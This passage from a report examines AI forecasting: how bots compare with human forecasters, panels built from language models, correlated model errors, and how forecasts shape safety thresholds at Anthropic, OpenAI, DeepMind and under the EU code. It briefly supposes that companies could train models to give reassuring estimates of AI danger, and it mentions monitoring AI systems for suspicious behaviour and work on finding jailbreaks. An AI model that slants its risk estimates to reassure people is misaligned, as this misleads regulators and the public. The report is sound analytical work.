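| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The points come from the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, −20 points means roughly that the bots gave 57% to something that happened when the professionals gave it 70%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, which is like the difference between 69.8% and 70% and is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

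### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in people staying ahead. (People on the other side have interests too. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public Metaculus contest that August, and works with a company that makes such agents.)

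Good Judgment first objects that the human scores are two years old and come from superforecasters who worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. Metaculus's contest answers much of this objection, because its professionals forecast live and Metaculus pools their answers. Good Judgment replies in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that those professionals are not its superforecasters and don't use its team process. That is true, but the difference between these two groups of excellent forecasters would have to be quite large to restore the gap of 2025.

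The company also objects that many of the market questions can be answered from sports or climate records. It would rather test forecasters on the questions its clients ask, which often concern new situations with little data. The objection seems fair, and it also applies to Metaculus's short-term questions.

The last complaint is about copying. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus worked out what copying is worth on the benchmark's scale for market questions, where higher is better:

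| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 50 |
| The benchmark's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none was demonstrably better, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so the comparison is fair even if the models copied them. But the result has limited relevance to expert elicitation, because the test models were barely better than a coin toss without a human crowd's estimate to start from, and most questions about rare harms from AI have no such price.

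### A Delphi panel without people

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced everyone in a Delphi study, including the coordinator, with language models. The analyst writes down the quantity to estimate and supplies the evidence. A model then answers five times, each time instructed to act as a different expert. For cyberattacks, these personas included a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer. Each persona gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons without seeing the others' answers. A model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone. The personas then revise their estimates, and the analyst takes the mean or median of the last round.

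Lorenz and Fritz checked the estimates against known scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one AI agent's score, showed the panel the other agents' scores and asked it to estimate the missing one. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were typically off by about five percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points. The correlations fell to 0.3 or below when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the models were evidently using what they knew about the agents.

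This is good evidence that a model can place a known AI system on a scale, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the method, because the personas answered only once in this test and never saw each other's reasons. Estimating how many criminals will use an AI system is also very different from filling a gap in a table of scores.

For quantities like that, a model's estimates can only be compared with those of human experts, and how good they look can depend on which experts were recruited. In SaferAI's pilot study, two panels had estimated the chance that attackers with a model's help would succeed in developing malicious software. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average. The two panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's estimates must have differed from the second panel's by at least 11.6 points.

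Even close agreement with every expert would show only that language models can imitate expert opinion cheaply, which is useful if the experts are right. The models' estimates could still be inaccurate. The 77 people who forecast Active Site's laboratory trial expected 27% of novices with access to language models to succeed, but 5.2% did. A panel of language models that reproduced these forecasts would have been just as wrong.

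The models' estimates for melting ice sheets differed from the experts'. Assuming strong warming, a human panel gave a median of 120 millimetres for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050, while both models' medians were about 65. Nobody can yet say which estimate is better. The human study dates from 2019, so it may well have been in the models' training data.

The clearest advantage of a model panel is that an analyst can question it afterwards and run it again. In a copy of SaferAI's ransomware study, the models' estimates of the ransom were strangely low. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay about $550,000. The models' written reasoning showed that most of the personas had multiplied the two to get $165,000, although the question was about the amount when a victim pays. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. Reconvening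 a human panel for this would have taken weeks. However, the mismatch with the human answers exposed the problem, and an analyst without them might have accepted the low figure.

Five personas on one model also add much less variety than five people would. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on one model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz advise against treating the final spread as a measure of uncertainty and suggest looking at first-round differences and disagreement between models instead.

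### 241 models, one answer

Using many different models does not necessarily restore the variety. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers ESPAI's question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Each model answered five times, and Kauk averaged the answers.

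| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

Some of the difference in spread comes from the method. Averaging five answers from a model removes random variation that remains in a person's single answer. Based on the study's reliability figures, single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of about 5.8 percentage points instead of 4.6, still far below the researchers' 23. Kauk's prompt also described four routes to catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI, that are not part of the survey question. This could have moved the models' answers closer together.

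Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasters, and thinks the 10% probably reflects what people have written and how companies train their models. The figure lies between the researchers' median and their mean, as a summary of published opinion would. The narrow range is therefore not a sign that 241 judges examined the evidence and agreed. Models released since March 2026 agreed even more closely than older ones.

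Models share errors on questions with known answers too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 settled Metaculus questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of them is $r$, averaging their forecasts reduces the error as much as averaging

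$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

forecasters with unrelated errors. For three models with $r = 0.77$ this is about 1.2, and it could never exceed 1.3 however many such models one added. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters, and a large crowd is worth five.

The 0.77 probably exaggerates the problem, since forecasters can share an error simply because nobody could have known the outcome. Two who independently say 50%, for example, will make exactly the same error whatever happens. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this difficulty by looking at tests where models can be wrong in different ways. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, did so 99.9% of the time, although the models have no publicly known connection.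 More accurate models also shared more errors, so a panel of better models won't necessarily be more varied.

Averaging similar forecasts improves accuracy very little. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the forecasts of seven models for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943, and pooling them improved the typical Brier score by less than 1%. Adding weak forecasters can make the combined forecast worse. In Metaculus's summer contest, the ten best bots scored almost the same as the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) recommends choosing accurate models that make different mistakes, and found that Grok 4 and a specially trained model differed most from the rest.

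Counting each model as a separate expert can badly distort a pooled estimate. Suppose five human experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.05%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with a median of 1%. Adding five models that each answer 10% raises the median to 10%. If the analyst counts the models as a single extra expert, it rises only to 3%. A panel of similar models would also hide most of the disagreement between experts, which accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts.

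### Questions nobody has tested them on

Risk estimates depend heavily on conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an epidemic if a model passes a virology test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts in the field thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and the experts were preparing a new test. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts made by AI.

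Models might eventually help separate causes from coincidences, which human panels do badly. An analyst could list ten yes-or-no facts about the world, such as whether AI progress is fast or whether there has been a recent attack, and ask a model for a forecast under all 1,024 combinations. No human panel would do this. There is no evidence yet that the model's answers would be any good, but the institute is using Freeciv to find out. Freeciv is a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

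The contests offer almost no guidance on rare events, because separating a 0.3% risk from a 1.5% risk takes something like a thousand settled forecasts of that kind, whether models or people make them. AI systems do get practice with unlikely outcomes, since about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

Models may be least useful for forecasting AI itself. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations came shortly afterwards. Models learn from text that is months or years old, so their best information is about the abilities of earlier models. Instructions can make this worse. Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly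 most of the time". Giving the status quo extra weight probably also made superforecasters' forecasts of AI benchmarks too low.

A model's estimate of the danger of models like itself may also be biased, because the company that trains it profits if regulators think the danger is small, and training affects the opinions a model expresses. An average of 10% hardly suggests that companies have trained their models to be reassuring, but an outsider would find it hard to tell if one of them did. Kauk also found that more expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. This could mean that more capable models estimate the risk more accurately, or only that they have absorbed more of the published debate. Kauk suggests testing this by training a model without the published estimates.

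### People and models together

People know things that no model has read. An engineer may have seen the results of an unreleased model, and a virologist may remember failed experiments that nobody wrote up. An analyst can put such facts into a model's briefing, but only if someone who knows them is willing to share them. People can also be held to account. A parliamentary committee can question an expert about an estimate, and a careless expert may lose their reputation. If the estimate came from a model, the official who chose to use it has to answer for it.

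This is a reason to combine the two, and the combination seems to work on ordinary questions even if the models are the weaker partner. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, started from an existing forecast $g$, usually from a market or a crowd, and moved it part of the way towards a model's forecast $f$:

$$h = g + \lambda\,(f-g)$$

If the market gives 70%, the model gives 55% and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The best $\lambda$ depends on past errors. It is positive if the model tends to be below the market when the market is too high and above it when the market is too low. A model can do this even if it is less accurate than the market overall.

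Tiwari and colleagues tested a fuller version of this, with four models, on 4,974 questions. The best model alone had a Brier score about 25% worse than the existing forecasts, yet adding the models improved those forecasts by 3.35%. The improvement was larger on questions where few people had traded or forecast, which is encouraging for small expert panels. However, the method leaves the existing forecast unchanged until it has at least 150 settled questions to learn from, and there may never be that many for rare harms.

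The models added about half as much value when they were shown the existing forecast before answering. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which showing models the median human forecast made them 17% to 28% more accurate. These results are compatible, because showing a model the human forecast can improve the model's own forecast while leaving it less to add to the humans' forecast.

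In an experiment with groups of two to 16 members, groups that mixed people and models also did better than groups of only people or only models. It is less clear what makes a person work well with a model. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) attributes success more to people's own abilities than to the model's test scores, but only 14 of the three-person teams in its main study had a model, and each of those teams chose how to use it.

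Mixed panels lose their advantage if the human members take their answers from a chatbot. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts shifted significantly towards the models', but they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it took its second measurement from February 2023, when few forecasters can have been relying on chatbots. Anyone running an expert panel today should probably ask members whether they used a model, and collect the models' forecasts separately.

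## How do forecasts enter decisions about deployment and policy?

Companies and governments use forecasts about language models to set thresholds at which stricter rules apply, decide when to start building safeguards, choose between safeguards, and tell legislators what to expect. Many documents don't make clear whether a forecast changed the decision or was only cited to support it. The clearest example of a forecast having an effect is Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met one of its own safety thresholds.

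### From a tolerable risk to a threshold

Governments care about risk, but a threshold has to be something that testers can measure. Forecasts can connect the two. The panel that forecast Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, in effect put the yearly chance of a major outbreak at about 0.2%, plus 0.02 percentage points for every 1% of novices who succeed with a model's help. If a government will tolerate a chance of 0.5% a year, the threshold is

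$$s = \frac{0.5 - 0.2}{0.02} = 15,$$

so stricter rules would begin when a trial finds that 15% of novices succeed. If it will tolerate only 0.3%, the threshold is 5%, and the models of mid-2025 had already reached it, since 5.2% of novices with models succeeded in the trial. A modest change in what the government tolerates therefore decides whether the rules apply now or perhaps years from now.

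METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with eight experts and ten superforecasters. They estimated how likely the pace of AI progress was to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Matching top researchers is a sensible threshold if such a jump is likely, but a threshold there would mostly produce false alarms if the jump is unlikely. METR ran the pilot to learn how to interpret test results, but 18 participants are too few to base a rule on.

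### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, makes forecasting part of compliance. For the main risks, a company defines measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

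Measure 1.1 allows a company to give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and to take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, but it doesn't have to use such forecasts and can rely on the judgement of its own staff. Measure 3.1 also lists expert panels and forecasts of general trends as examples of ways to gather information about a risk.

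A distribution is much more useful here than a single date. Suppose a company estimates a 25% chance of reaching the next tier by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of 2030, and its safeguards take a year to build. If it starts building them at the end of 2027, a year before the median date, there is a 50% chance that a model will reach that tier before the safeguards are ready. Starting at the end of 2026 cuts that chance to 25%. If the company reports only "2028", the regulator can't see this choice.

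Under Measure 4.2, the estimates can oblige a company to act, because it must do so if a risk is unacceptable or if it can reasonably foresee that the risk soon will be. It may have to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the tests and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Taking past accuracy seriously would mean moving many forecast dates earlier. Most participants in the biology study expected models to match the best team of virologists after 2030, but a model did so by April 2025.

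The code is much less strict about the form of estimates. A company must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it can use a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate", which nobody can score. Measure 1.1 doesn't require companies to compare old timelines with what happened, but they must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and every update, so officials could make the comparison themselves.

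According to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, the code had 29 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Full enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that signatories were still discussing the safety chapter on 17 July. The code shows that a regulator can demand a forecast, but it is too early to tell whether such a forecast can delay a release.

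### Expected abilities in company policies

OpenAI's strictest threshold for AI research depends on what observers can already see. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the threshold is reached if an AI agent outperforms human research scientists, or if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI labels the second condition a lagging indicator.

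OpenAI has still acted on expectations in biology. In June 2025 it announced that it expected its coming models to reach the "high" risk level there. The next month it applied the safeguards for that level to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The safeguards were ready in time, but the decision to apply them reflected OpenAI's own tests of the model as well as its earlier expectation.

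Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level of ability, so that it gets a warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The size of the gap is an implicit forecast of how much models will improve between rounds. If a score normally rises by ten points between rounds, a ten-point gap is just enough. If progress doubles, a model can pass both the alert threshold and the critical level between rounds.

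Anthropic's safety roadmap includes preparations for attackers who may not exist yet. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building a method that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug-bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. It reasoned that it might later have to stop more sophisticated attackers, perhaps backed by a state. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target date as 1 January 2027 and the company's confidence as "moderate". Anthropic finished on 6 October. The expectation of stronger attackers clearly shaped the work, but Anthropic gave no probability or date for their arrival.

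### How Anthropic met a threshold by expecting to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before.

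A doubling of the pace of progress counts only under certain conditions. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can be enough.

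The pace of overall progress is not the same as the speed of researchers, who would have to become far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the difference. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software. Let $g$ be the normal growth in capabilities and $g_s$ the part that comes from software. If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the total means multiplying software progress by

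$$\frac{g + g_s}{g_s} = 1 + \frac{g}{g_s}.$$

Software progress has to speed up by a factor of 3 if software normally supplies half of the growth, and by a factor of 2.5 if it supplies two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for some uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates that researchers have to speed up by four to nine times, then raises this to perhaps ten times because good ideas get harder to find.

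Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra considers surprisingly close to her own figure. The match is weak support for that figure, because she derived it using a chain of simplifying assumptions and because self-reported speed-ups can be wrong. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them slower.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of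 the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR also carried out a broader assessment, in which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

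| METR's estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% range for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

If the 95% range is read as a range of probabilities for the true figure, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the figure was at least 2. A rule that required Anthropic to have observed a doubling would therefore have had nearly even odds of being met. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, which bears on Anthropic's condition about the future trend.

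Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

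A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was unsure. This is compatible with the later statement, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

Here a forecast did change a decision. Without the word "expect" in its policy, Anthropic could have kept waiting for clearer measurements. But outsiders can't score the forecast, because Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or by when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models.

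The consequences of the decision are less clear. In the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". At this threshold, it plans to record all critical work on AI development and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and by AI systems. It also plans deeper tests of its models' motives and regular risk reports with outside review. Anthropic's policy recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, but the company won't commit to adopting them on its own.

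On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The threshold addresses the same concern, and the timing is suggestive, but neither proves that the forecast caused the pause.

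### Would 850 lives a year justify the safeguards?

Choosing whether to adopt a safeguard needs a forecast of the risk with it and without it. In the biology study's influenza scenario, the median yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 1.25%, or 0.4% with protected models and checks on DNA orders. Counting 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the safeguards avert

$$(0.0125 - 0.004) \times 100{,}000 = 850$$

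expected deaths a year. Such an epidemic would come about once in 250 years instead of once in 80, and most governments that paid for the safeguards would never see a benefit.

Suppose the safeguards cost $2 billion a year and the government values preventing a death at $10 million. The benefit is then $8.5 billion and the government should go ahead. But that assumes the frightening scenario has come true. The later panel, which forecast the laboratory trial, estimated the risk in 2028 as things stood. (Its definition of an outbreak was slightly wider.) If the safeguards always remove 68% of the risk, as they do in the scenario, the results are as follows:

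| Estimate of yearly risk | Risk without safeguards | Expected deaths averted | Benefit | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median in the influenza scenario | 1.25% | 850 | $8.5 billion | Yes |
| Upper quartile as things stand | 1% | 680 | $6.8 billion | Yes |
| Median as things stand | 0.3% | 204 | $2.04 billion | Barely |
| Lower quartile as things stand | 0.005% | 3.4 | $34 million | No |

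The better choice changes within the middle half of the experts' answers. The break-even risk is about 0.29%, almost exactly the median estimate, so the median gives an official very little guidance. The mean of the three estimates of current risk is 0.435%, which gives a benefit of about $3 billion and favours the safeguards. The official's choice between the median and the mean would therefore determine the decision.

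The other inputs matter just as much. If the safeguards account for only half of the drop from 1.25% to 0.4%, their benefit at the median risk falls to $1 billion and they are no longer worth their cost. On the other hand, an epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people. Righetti's estimates for GovAI imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which would make the benefit about $29 billion at the median risk but still less than half a billion dollars at the lower quartile.

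At some prices, the experts' disagreement wouldn't change the decision. Safeguards that cost $20 million a year would be worth buying on every row of the table, while at $10 billion a year no row would justify them unless epidemics are deadlier than assumed. Before paying for another panel, an official should check whether the price of the safeguards puts the break-even point inside the experts' range. If it does, better evidence on the risk could be very valuable.

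Choosing between two safeguards that cost the same is easier because it doesn't require knowing the level of risk. A safeguard that removes 50% of the risk is better than one that removes 30%, whether the risk is 0.005% or 1%. This works only if both percentages apply to the same risk. Checks on DNA orders also stop attackers who don't use AI, while protecting a model doesn't, so which is better depends on how much of the danger comes from AI.

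### What legislators are told

Legislators mostly get forecasts as background. An expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, identified and ranked more than 100 possible future benefits, risks and policy needs. According to the OECD (2025), the group's scenarios then became a key input to a meeting on how governments should manage AI. This shows that a forecast reached officials, but not that it changed a law.

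More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for governments. It describes several paths AI could take up to 2030, from a plateau to rapid acceleration. It makes no policy recommendations, so decisions remain with the governments. The UK's AI Security Institute has also sought direct evidence, including the RAND study of cyberattacks.

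A fixed threshold in a law can become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold when legislators chose it. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the Act's code of practice assumed that about five to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. In a statement published with the code, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years and asked the European Commission to update it.

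They also complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking the frontier of AI and working out what it meant for the Office, and recommended a special unit for this. A legislature could reduce the problem by writing the forecast into the law, for example by requiring a review once more than 20 companies are above the line, so that the review doesn't depend on somebody noticing.

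### Too late, or too precise?

People who want forecasts in safety rules argue that measurement comes too late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark shows that research has sped up, the company has already done the research and trained the models. If METR's suspicion about July is right, even a rule that allowed for expectations took effect almost four months late.

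But forecasts can also predict advances too late. A government that had planned its DNA checks around the experts' median date for the virology result would have aimed for the 2030s, and the median FrontierMath forecast for 2030 would also have led it to expect slower progress than occurred. This is a reason to plan around the early end of the experts' range, though that doesn't help much if nearly all the experts make the same mistake.

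Some critics worry that people will mistake survey numbers for measurements. For a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used its model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

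A company can also pick the number that suits it, and Anthropic's August report is a mild example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

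Forecasts are easy to cite selectively, since nobody can yet prove them wrong. Someone who opposes the biological safeguards can cite an expert who puts the risk at 0.005%, and someone who supports them can cite a figure of 1% from the same panel. Companies' incentives are also mixed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that in November Anthropic was about to sell shares. A forecast of very fast progress could attract investors, and a frank warning could protect the company if they later sued.

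Some critics would rather rely on precaution, acting against a serious danger without waiting for a reliable estimate. The European code endorses this where data are missing, but the same passage tells companies to extrapolate current trends in AI development. Precaution still needs at least a rough forecast, because no one can guard against every imaginable danger. It does shift the burden of proof, so a regulator could require the $20 million safeguards without defending a particular risk estimate, but would need a stronger argument for a $2 billion programme.

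Measurement is the strongest alternative to forecasting that critics offer, and METR's work at Anthropic shows how much it can add. In eleven weeks with internal data, METR produced evidence that no outside panel could have had. But the estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and how much of the acceleration was due to AI remained a guess. Measurement narrows disagreement about the present, but people still have to judge what will happen next.

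Measure 4.2 of the European code deals with part of this dispute. A company must act early if it can foresee that a risk will become unacceptable, but it can't use a reassuring forecast to excuse a risk that is already unacceptable. As a result, some companies will build safeguards a year or two before they need them. That seems reasonable when the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm, but it is harder to defend when they would keep a useful model off the market.

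The secrecy is easier to fix. Anthropic could have published a probability that its index would grow at twice the old rate over the following 12 months, and the rule for settling the question. If publishing the forecast would have helped its rivals, Anthropic could have left it with METR or the AI Office and released it after the 12 months.
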